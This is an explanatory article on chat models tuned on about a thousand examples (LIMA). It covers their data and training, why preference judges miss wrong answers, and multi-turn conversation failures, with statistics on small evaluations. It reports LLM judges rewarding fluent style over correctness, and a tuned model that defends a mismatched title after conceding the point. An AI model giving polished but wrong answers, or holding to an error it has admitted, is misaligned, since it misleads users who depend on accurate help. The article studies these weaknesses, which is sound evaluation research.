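# Where chat models tuned on about a thousand examples fall short: conversation and complex tasks

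## What is a chat model tuned on a thousand examples?

A chat model is a language model that replies to a user's messages as an assistant would. Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). This produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further on example prompts paired with the responses they want, which adjusts the network's weights to make those responses more probable. The objective is still next-token prediction, applied to different text. Developers then train most commercial chatbots further using human judgements of which response is better.

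A small-data tuned model is a base model turned into an assistant by SFT on roughly 1,000 curated examples. The best-known one is LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", a name also used for its dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta AI, tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on exactly 1,000 curated examples, with no reinforcement learning. In early 2023 it was unclear how much SFT a base model needs. Some developers used tens of thousands of examples, and others used instruction mixtures, large datasets combined from many sources, which could run to millions.

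### Why a base model does not reliably answer

On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, another question, an exam rubric, or nothing at all. A base model has learned to continue text in any of these ways. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting web text is a different task from doing what a user asks.

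*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives recent examples of base models failing to answer prompts. One prompt asked for a creative solution for Clara, a pre-med student struggling with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added another question about how Clara might decide what to do. The base version of Gemma-3-12B continued the prompt as if writing an exam paper, offering partial credit for good ideas. Coding prompts that ended with a closing code delimiter often produced no output, probably because the delimiter resembles the end of a document. Tuned models made the opposite mistake when given an unfinished sentence to complete, often commenting on it or asking what the user wanted.

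The base model may still have the relevant knowledge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations. Both correctly answered a question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. Conventional benchmarks barely distinguished the two models.

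Newer base models may already follow some instructions before SFT begins. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and had another model label each output as an answer or a mere continuation. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of these models when given only the question. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template, a fixed text that presents the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes these models' instruction-following to synthetic data in pretraining. The LLaMA models of 2023 are therefore a cleaner test of what a thousand examples can do.

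LIMA used about a thirteenth as much SFT data as InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, and skipped InstructGPT's two later training stages. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, then 33,000 to train a model of human preferences and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the untuned GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had in-context examples, which are example exchanges placed in the prompt.

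### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues expected this to work because of a conjecture they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the tuning stages, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains many formats, such as forum quarrels, advertisements, encyclopedia entries and patient explanations. On this view, tuning teaches the model only which of these formats an assistant uses.

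If tuning mostly selects a format, a rather small set of examples should be enough, because a format takes far fewer examples to convey than a body of knowledge does. That made small sets attractive, since training on them takes little compute and a few people can read every item. The hypothesis that tuning mostly selects a format is disputed, partly because *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 examples of a specific task improve a model at that task far more than LIMA's 1,000 general ones. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, a small set could be enough for requests in which format is most of the difficulty and fall short on others.

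### What the thousand examples contain

Zhou and colleagues wanted responses that were similar in style and prompts that were as varied as possible. Three quarters of the examples came from public websites.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
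| wikiHow articles | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the authors | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The whole set contains roughly 750,000 tokens. Judging by the average lengths, wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the text. A typical wikiHow example uses the article's title, such as "How to cook an omelette?", as the prompt and the article's body as the response.

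Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities. The team discarded five niche ones, divided the rest into 75 scientific and technical communities and 99 others, and sampled so that the largest communities did not dominate the sample. They took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. Automatic filters removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The technical communities include mathematics and programming, but the training examples from them are forum explanations, such as one on the difference between a minimum and an infimum.

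The team selected the Reddit examples by hand because the site's most popular replies are often jokes. The 150 examples from WritingPrompts are mainly short fiction and poems. The team also took one example from each of 50 generation tasks, such as summarizing and paraphrasing, in Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks.

The researchers wrote the remaining 200 prompts and responses themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone. Many of the responses briefly acknowledge the question before answering it, a pattern that improved results in preliminary trials. Thirteen of the prompts are toxic or malicious to some degree, and these are answered with a partial or full refusal and an explanation. All 1,000 examples are single-turn, with one prompt and one response.

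### How the team trained the model

The team started with LLaMA 65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models. They trained it on the 1,000 examples for up to 15 epochs (complete passes over the data) in batches of 32, or fewer than 500 updates of the weights. They cut longer texts off at 2,048 tokens and ended each utterance with a new special token, because LLaMA's existing end-of-text token might have picked up other associations in pretraining.

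Deciding when to stop training LIMA took human judgement. Developers usually track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text held back from training, because rising perplexity normally means that the model is overfitting. But LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose while its responses improved. The team therefore read responses to 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

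### What the human study found

The main evaluation used 300 single-turn test prompts. A second group of authors wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit's AskReddit forum. The prompts were short, averaging about 30 tokens. Each model produced one response per prompt. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's response with a competitor's and marked one as better, or neither as significantly better.

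Zhou and colleagues report that annotators rated LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, an older model trained with human feedback. These percentages include ties, so annotators strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The comparisons used the April 2023 versions of these products, which have long since been superseded. LIMA did better against Alpaca 65B, which the team made by tuning the same LLaMA base model on 52,000 machine-generated examples. This comparison is the most telling because the two models share a base model and the one tuned on more examples did worse.

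The annotators were reasonably consistent. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, two crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, with half a point given when only one marked a tie. GPT-4, given the same instructions, agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time and produced largely the same ranking.

The team also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on their own merits. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while 6 failed to meet the prompt's requirements. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set held an example somewhat related in format. The team added 13 prompts to the seven that had no related example. Of the responses to these 20 out-of-distribution prompts, 9 were excellent and 4 failed. That is encouraging, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The two groups of prompt writers had also been in significant contact beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues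 acknowledge that the data shows shared assumptions. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### Whether more of the same data helped

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a larger training set would work better. They tuned a smaller base model, LLaMA 7B, on increasingly large sets of the filtered Stack Exchange answers. They then sampled five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade each one for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average score stayed flat even when the training set grew sixteenfold.

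Other changes to the data did affect the score. With 2,000 examples in each case, training on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than training on unfiltered ones. It also scored higher than training on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The team attributed this second difference to more diverse prompts, but acknowledged that the two websites may differ in other ways.

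The flat curve became a standard argument for small training sets, but it supports less than people have often inferred from it. All the additional data came from one source, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if other kinds were added, such as worked mathematics problems or dialogues. The grading was also coarse. Its instructions describe relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, and reserve the top mark for well-organized text that uses headings or lists, but they don't include correctness in the description of any grade. A model that made fewer factual or arithmetical errors after training on more data could therefore have received the same score.

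### The tests that later studies use

Researchers have since used a wider set of tests on models tuned on little data. Two of these tests rely on a judge, normally another language model. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In the second turn, the user might ask the model to rewrite its first answer with every sentence starting with the letter A. In AlpacaEval, which is single-turn, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model under test. The judge tends to favour longer responses, so Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to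 estimate the win rate if both responses were equally long.

The others measure benchmark accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right against a fixed key or an automatic test:

- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. Guessing gives 25%, and its creators put expert performance at about 89.8%. They designed it to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining.
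- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, holds 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. About 1,000 of them are for testing, and only the final answer counts.
- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, asks for 164 short Python functions and runs each one against unit tests, 7.7 on average. The score called pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every test.
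- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. There are 25 types. A strict score takes the response as it stands, and a loose one forgives stray formatting or an introductory line.

Some of these tests are too easy for the best current models. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), leading MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report MMLU scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped separating the top models. The tests are still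 useful for the narrower purpose of comparing copies of one modest base model after SFT on different data.

### What the original study did not measure

Zhou and colleagues reported no results on MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval in the LIMA paper, although all three existed by 2021. They didn't count correct sums or working programs, or test tasks that require a long series of dependent steps. They tested conversation in a small separate trial, in which LIMA lost track of the user's request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 chats. They also didn't systematically test how precisely LIMA follows instructions, where the size of the dataset does seem to matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that carefully selected subsets raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full training set did better on IFEval.

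In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Writing such examples takes a great deal of mental effort, which makes the method hard to scale up, and the model was less robust than commercial products. LIMA usually gave good responses, but an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak one. The main comparison drew only one response per prompt, so it did not measure how much LIMA's answers to the same prompt varied.

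## Why did preference tests miss the weaknesses?

Win rates come from judges who have no answer key, so a wrong answer loses only if the judge notices the error and gives it enough weight. In LIMA's human study, Zhou and colleagues told crowd workers to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with a question. They then asked the workers to choose the answer that would satisfy them best, without mentioning correctness.

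A win rate is also relative. One of two wrong answers can still win, so a model can win most comparisons while getting most of the questions wrong. A weakness lowers the win rate only if the prompts expose it. LIMA's test prompts came from the research team and AskReddit, so bad arithmetic probably had little effect on the result.

### How a fluent wrong answer can win

Sometimes the judge misses the error. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this for questions with a single right answer. In this model, a judge without an answer key must solve the problem and then check whether a response matches that solution. When a correct response competes with a wrong one, the judge recognizes the correct one with probability *c*, the probability that the judge's own solution is right. Otherwise, the judge's solution is wrong and will usually match neither response, at least when there are many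 possible answers. Length, tone or layout can then decide which response the judge prefers. If a judge can solve 60% of the problems, style could decide up to 40% of such comparisons.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 scored a long answer that reversed a cultural fact 7 or 8 out of 10, and a brief, accurate answer 5 or 6. RewardBench, a benchmark for testing judges, then listed the long answer as the better one.

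A judge can also detect a difference in correctness but give more weight to something else. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and detail. It used each judge's choices to estimate how much weight the judge gave each attribute. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Judges that chose different winners still usually agreed about the attributes, but they agreed much less about the facts. They agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer.

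### LIMA's examples against task examples

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Mohit Raghavendra and two colleagues, shows the gap between win rate and accuracy most clearly. They tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples to make LIMA-1k, and tuned the same base model on 1,000 examples of a single task to make Task-1k. They trained one version of Task-1k on problems from GSM8K's training set and another on SubQA, a set of multi-hop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to find another. For example, to say which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model must first identify her as Shirley Temple.

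The team measured each model's accuracy and then had GPT-4o compare the responses, using the wording from the LIMA study.

| Test | LIMA-1k accuracy | Task-1k accuracy | Judge preferred LIMA-1k | Judge preferred Task-1k | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | about 84% | under 1% | about 14% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o often preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Task-1k's accuracy was 31.8 points higher than LIMA-1k's, so on at least 31.8% of the questions Task-1k was right and LIMA-1k was wrong. GPT-4o preferred Task-1k or neither on less than 15%, though the published preferences are approximate and add up to only about 99%. Even if all of those cases and the missing 1% fell on questions that only Task-1k got right, GPT-4o would still have preferred LIMA-1k's wrong answer to Task-1k's right one on about one question in six. The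 true share could be lower if the scoring program overlooked correct numbers in the middle of LIMA-1k's paragraphs. Task-1k had learned to put its final number after a fixed marker, where a program can easily find it.

The judge favoured the more accurate model on the multi-hop questions, so win rates do not always mislead. But Task-1k won 57% of these comparisons with only 36% of its answers correct, so a wrong answer won at least 21% of the comparisons. The test also had only 100 questions.

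### Was GPT-4o judging helpfulness?

GPT-4o may have been following its instructions when it judged against Task-1k on GSM8K, the test where the model's answers looked least like an assistant's. Those answers are terse. In a problem about Natalia selling hair clips, the sample answer poses a sub-question about May, computes 48/2 = 24, poses another about the total, adds the two months and prints 72 after four hash signs. Someone looking for help might well prefer a friendlier explanation. The SubQA format is closer to ordinary chat because it restates the question, says it will go step by step, and ends with a sentence giving the final answer.

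GPT-4o could nearly always solve GSM8K's problems, so it probably could have caught most of the errors if told to look for them. The instructions and the weight GPT-4o gave to presentation are therefore likelier causes than inability. A simple preference for formatting or length seems less likely. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, GPT-4o scored 0.10. It also showed almost no preference between shorter and longer answers.

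The helpfulness explanation makes the judge's choices easier to understand, but the win rate still does not measure mathematical ability. A person who asks how many clips Natalia sold needs the right number, however pleasant the wording. The team could have separated the two explanations by rewriting Task-1k's answers in a conversational style or by telling GPT-4o to check the arithmetic first, but it did neither.

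### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Human judges had missed similar weaknesses a year earlier. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the then-popular shortcut of fine-tuning an open base model on ChatGPT's outputs. The base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. The team trained on portions of different sizes to measure the effect of more data.

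In a blind test, about 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Their ratings of the imitation models soon levelled off as the imitation data grew, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so this comparison could not reveal a weakness in coding.

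Benchmarks gave a much less flattering picture. The team tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, coding with HumanEval, and broader knowledge and problem solving with MMLU. On all three, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the broad imitation data grew. Larger base models did better. The results on Natural Questions also show what happened when the team used about 6,000 synthetic examples of that particular task instead:

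| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Examples resembling Natural Questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of these differences may come from format, because Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short reference answer. A chatty model can state the right name in a full sentence and get no credit, while the targeted examples taught answers of a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. That could explain some of the fall below the base model, but it explains the lack of progress on MMLU less well, because the answer options there are fixed.

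Style, by contrast, improved quickly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's outputs to have an authoritative tone, compared with 99% after only 20 million tokens of training. One imitation model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but Gudibande and colleagues found its answer completely inaccurate. They concluded that crowd workers who lacked expertise or had little time could miss such errors.

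This study is more informative about imitating a style than about dataset size. Its training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, or from less than half of LIMA's size to 200 times its size, and ChatGPT wrote the responses. The weakness in evaluation also applies to models tuned on small datasets. A model can learn to sound like a good assistant long before it becomes more accurate, and a preference test may register only the change in style.

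### How much judges penalize errors

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly in *Style Outweighs Substance* by damaging good responses. They started with a highly rated 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. In one version, they changed an important fact in every answer. In others, they used a model to rewrite the answers while keeping the facts. GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

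| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differed in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false statement may take up one sentence. Even so, a penalty for brevity almost five times as large as the penalty for a serious error is hard to defend.

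Feuer and colleagues also found that judged scores and accuracy can move in opposite directions. They took a base model that had gone through SFT on the Magpie dataset and tested it before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Preference tuning raised the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, but its average accuracy on knowledge benchmarks fell from 23.6% to 21.8%.

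A judge can predict human votes fairly well and still be a poor guide to accuracy. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses, but correlations of only 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of benchmarks that have fixed answers.

### Do newer judges still reward style?

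Many model judges prefer markdown even when the content is the same. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 for its preference for markdown, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40. The preference seems to go beyond any real gain in readability. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The preference doesn't make a judge less accurate if the judge drops it whenever the plainer answer is correct, but we can't tell whether judges do this from pairs with identical content.

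*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style sways judges, using RM-Bench, which presents good and subtly flawed answers in several styles. GPT-6 Astra chose the good answer 91.8% of the time when both had the same style, and 90.1% when the flawed one was more elaborate. For JEV, a much cheaper judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning, the rate fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. Style therefore has little effect on one of the strongest current judges, but it can still mislead a cheap one.

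Judges have also become much better at recognizing correct answers. JudgeBench has 350 response pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and guessing would pick the correct response about 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini picked it 64.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 71.7% and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. The 2023 and 2024 studies of models tuned on small datasets used judges older than any of these, so their win rates on mathematics and coding are less reliable than those a strong judge would give today.

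Open-ended prose is still difficult to judge. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, without reference material, whether general responses contained hallucinations (invented or false statements). The judges agreed with human labels only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, barely better than chance, yet their average stated confidence was above 90%. Agreement rose to about 69% for summaries, where the judges could consult the source document. Chat comparisons like LIMA's resemble the task without reference material, because the judge usually has only the prompt and two plausible answers.

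## What goes wrong in conversation, and how much do thirty dialogues repair?

LIMA's main evaluation covered only the first reply, so it could not show weaknesses that appear later in a conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested conversation separately in 10 short chats and found that LIMA often lost track of what the user wanted. After they added 30 dialogues to the training set and tuned the base model again, nearly all of these failures disappeared. The improvement is probably real, but the test was too small and too loosely controlled to show its size or exact cause.

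### How a model receives a conversation

Because a language model keeps no record of a conversation between replies, chat software stores the messages and passes the whole exchange to the model as a single text each time the user sends a new message. The model continues that text with a reply, which the software adds to the record.

Write *u* for the user's messages and *a* for the assistant's replies. The model draws its first reply from the distribution

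P(a₁ | u₁)

and its third from

P(a₃ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃).

The input grows with every exchange and includes the model's own replies, so a mistake in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

LIMA uses a special end-of-turn token to separate messages. Each of its 1,000 training examples consists of a prompt, the token, a response and the token again. SFT therefore gave LIMA practice only in responding to an opening prompt. In a conversation, the user's next message comes after the second end-of-turn token, where every training example ended.

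That puts the second reply out of distribution. The input is far longer than most of the training prompts, and most of it can be the assistant's own writing. The new message may also make no sense on its own. If a user writes "Could you turn it into a fictional essay?", the model has to connect "it" with the previous answer, keep the right parts and replace the rest. LIMA's training set included a few rewriting tasks, such as summarizing and paraphrasing, but the user supplied the text in the prompt.

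Pretraining partly makes up for this. Web text includes interviews, plays and forum threads, so a base model is trained on many passages in which one speaker responds to another, though far fewer in which an assistant revises its own work.

LIMA was not unusual in relying on single-turn examples. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-tuning research has mainly used question-and-answer data without earlier turns, and that many open models acquired conversational ability only as a side effect of training on large mixed datasets. Another survey, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), cites research in which treating each round independently during SFT led to forgotten context and incoherent replies. A dataset of 1,000 single-turn examples is an extreme case because it has no later rounds.

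### What happened in the ten conversations

Zhou and colleagues held 10 live conversations with LIMA, in which a person wrote each message after reading the previous reply. They rated each of the 42 replies fail, pass or excellent, the same scale they had used for single answers.

LIMA conversed better than expected from its training data, with replies that were often coherent and referred to earlier parts of the conversation. But in 6 of the 10 conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Of its 42 replies, 15 (36%) were failures, three times the 12% rate the team found in 50 single-turn responses. The rate for later replies alone was probably higher, because the 42 include 10 opening replies, which are single-turn answers. If about one of those failed, then 14 of the 32 later replies did, or 44%.

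In one conversation, the user told LIMA that it was a scientist who had just invented a time machine and asked where it would travel first. LIMA chose 1969, to watch Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and explained why the landing mattered. The user then asked for a fictional essay based on this answer. LIMA repeated the answer almost word for word and added a paragraph about an unreliable machine that could reach only dates within the scientist's lifetime, but it still did not tell a story. When the user asked for a title, LIMA gave a suitable one that named the Apollo 11 mission.

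The user then complained that the essay did not describe the landing, and asked for a rewrite that imagined seeing it. LIMA opened with the same two paragraphs for the third time, then added a scene in which the scientist hides near the landing site, hears the engines and watches the astronauts emerge. Buzz Aldrin comes out before Neil Armstrong, which reverses the real order and conflicts with the opening paragraphs, where Armstrong takes the famous first step. Finally, the user asked for a one-sentence summary of the essay. LIMA restated its first answer, that it would go to 1969 because the landing was so important, and left out the new scene.

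LIMA had access to the earlier text, since it kept copying it, but it failed to separate what the user wanted to keep from what the user wanted to change. Copying is an easy mistake for a model trained to continue text, because a passage that appears once in a document often appears again. LIMA's tuning data had no examples showing that a user who asks for a rewrite doesn't want the old wording repeated. This explanation fits the example, but the team did not test it.

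### What the thirty dialogues changed

Zhou and colleagues wrote 10 of the additional dialogues themselves. They based the other 20 on Stack Exchange comment chains, which they edited to match the assistant's style. They then tuned the base model on all 1,030 examples, rather than continuing to train LIMA, and held 10 new conversations based on the same prompts.

The paper reports the failures as counts and the excellent replies as percentages, from which the remaining figures follow:

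| | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled | 42 | 46 |
| Excellent | 19 (45.2%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Pass | 8 (19.0%) | 10 (21.7%) |
| Fail | 15 (35.7%) | 1 (2.2%) |

The team also compared each pair of conversations as a whole. The model with dialogue data was significantly better in 7 of the 10 pairs and tied with the original in the other 3.

The thirty dialogues made up only 3% of the new training set, though each contains more than one reply. Zhou and colleagues argued that the large change from so little data and the original model's ability to converse at all support the superficial alignment hypothesis. They found a similar effect when they added six examples of highly structured text.

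The public release of the LIMA data probably includes the dialogues too. GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA* lists 1,030 training examples, which matches the original 1,000 plus the 30 dialogues. Models that other researchers describe as "tuned on LIMA" may therefore have had some conversational training.

### The title that did not fit the story

The new model handled the time-machine conversation much better, though some problems remained. This time it chose ancient Egypt. When the user asked for a fictional essay, it wrote a story without pasting in its first answer. In the story, the traveller sets the controls for 2500 BC, shares a meal with the royal adviser Imhotep and flies home wondering whether the pyramid will ever be finished.

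The model proposed the title "Ancient Astronauts: A Fictional Account of Alien Visitation in Ancient Egypt", although the story had no aliens or astronauts. When the user asked how they were relevant, the model explained that some people believe aliens visited ancient Egypt. The user pointed out that the story had nothing to do with this. The model agreed but still defended the title, saying that the traveller also came from an advanced civilization and shared knowledge with the Egyptians. It never offered a better title. When the user then asked for a bullet-point summary, the model summarized the story correctly.

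The thirty dialogues repaired only part of the problem. The new model responded to the latest message, remembered what the story contained and changed format when asked. It had also learned to concede a point, but it did not go on to make the correction. The original model had done better on this one request, since its Apollo title suited its essay.

The example also shows that the labels were lenient. At least three of the new model's replies in this conversation are questionable: the title, the explanation and the defence. Only one reply in all 10 conversations was labelled a "fail", so at least two of these three must have passed. The 2.2% failure rate could therefore leave out replies with obvious faults.

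### How much could be chance?

A failure rate based on 46 replies has a wide margin of error. The usual formula, which assumes that an average varies according to a bell curve, puts the true rate between about −2% and 6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that this formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which includes every rate that would make the observed count unsurprising and never goes below zero.

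For 1 failure in 46 replies, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.4% to 11.3%. An exact method gives almost the same upper limit, 11.5%. For the original model's 15 failures in 42, the Wilson interval is 23% to 51%. The two ranges are far apart, so if every reply were an independent trial, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference.

The 42 replies are not independent, because those in the same conversation share a topic, a user and earlier text. Once LIMA had misunderstood the request for an essay, that misunderstanding was part of the input for every later reply, and it repeated the same two paragraphs. A conversation that starts badly is likely to contain several failures, and one on an easy topic may contain none. The 42 replies therefore provide less information than 42 unrelated answers would.

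*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to adjust standard errors for questions that come in groups, or clusters. If the results within each cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, no adjustment is needed. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one.

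A rule from survey research gives a sense of the effect on LIMA's test. *GYROval* (2026), which applies the rule to the evaluation of language models, states it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of observations in a cluster and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The new model's conversations averaged 4.6 replies. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.8, and the 46 replies would be worth about 16 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 11% to about 22%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. With one failure in the whole sample, there is no good way to estimate ρ for the new model.

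Counting conversations avoids the problem. The new model failed once, so 1 of its 10 conversations contained a failure, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%. At least 6 of the original model's 10 conversations contained one, and the interval for 6 in 10 is about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap slightly. The data still favour the new model, but it could fail at some point in a third of its conversations.

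More elaborate corrections would not make up for such a small sample. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard adjustment, five times as many as either model had. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

### The seven wins

The comparison of whole conversations gives the best statistical evidence, because it treats each pair of conversations as one observation and makes use of the repeated prompts. When two models face the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, since this removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

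A sign test suits this kind of result. It sets aside the three ties and asks how often the other seven would all favour the same model if the dialogues had made no difference. Each of the seven would then be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability that all seven agree is

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

The factor of 2 allows for either model to be the winner. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the improvement is statistically significant.

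One different verdict could change that. If one of the ties had been a win for the original model, the result would have been 7 to 1 and the probability about 0.07. If one of the seven wins had gone the other way, it would have been 6 to 1 and about 0.13. Each verdict is an opinion on whether one conversation was significantly better than another, and Zhou and colleagues do not report who the judges were or whether they knew which model was which. The small probability makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out bias from a judge who expected the dialogues to help.

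### The same prompts, in short live chats

Reusing the prompts made the comparison fairer but limited the test to 10 starting points. Twenty different prompts would have made the comparison less precise but covered more of what users might ask. The team had also seen the original model fail on these prompts before gathering the 30 dialogues. People who have just watched a model mishandle requests for rewrites may unintentionally include such requests in the dialogues they write. New opening prompts would have removed this doubt.

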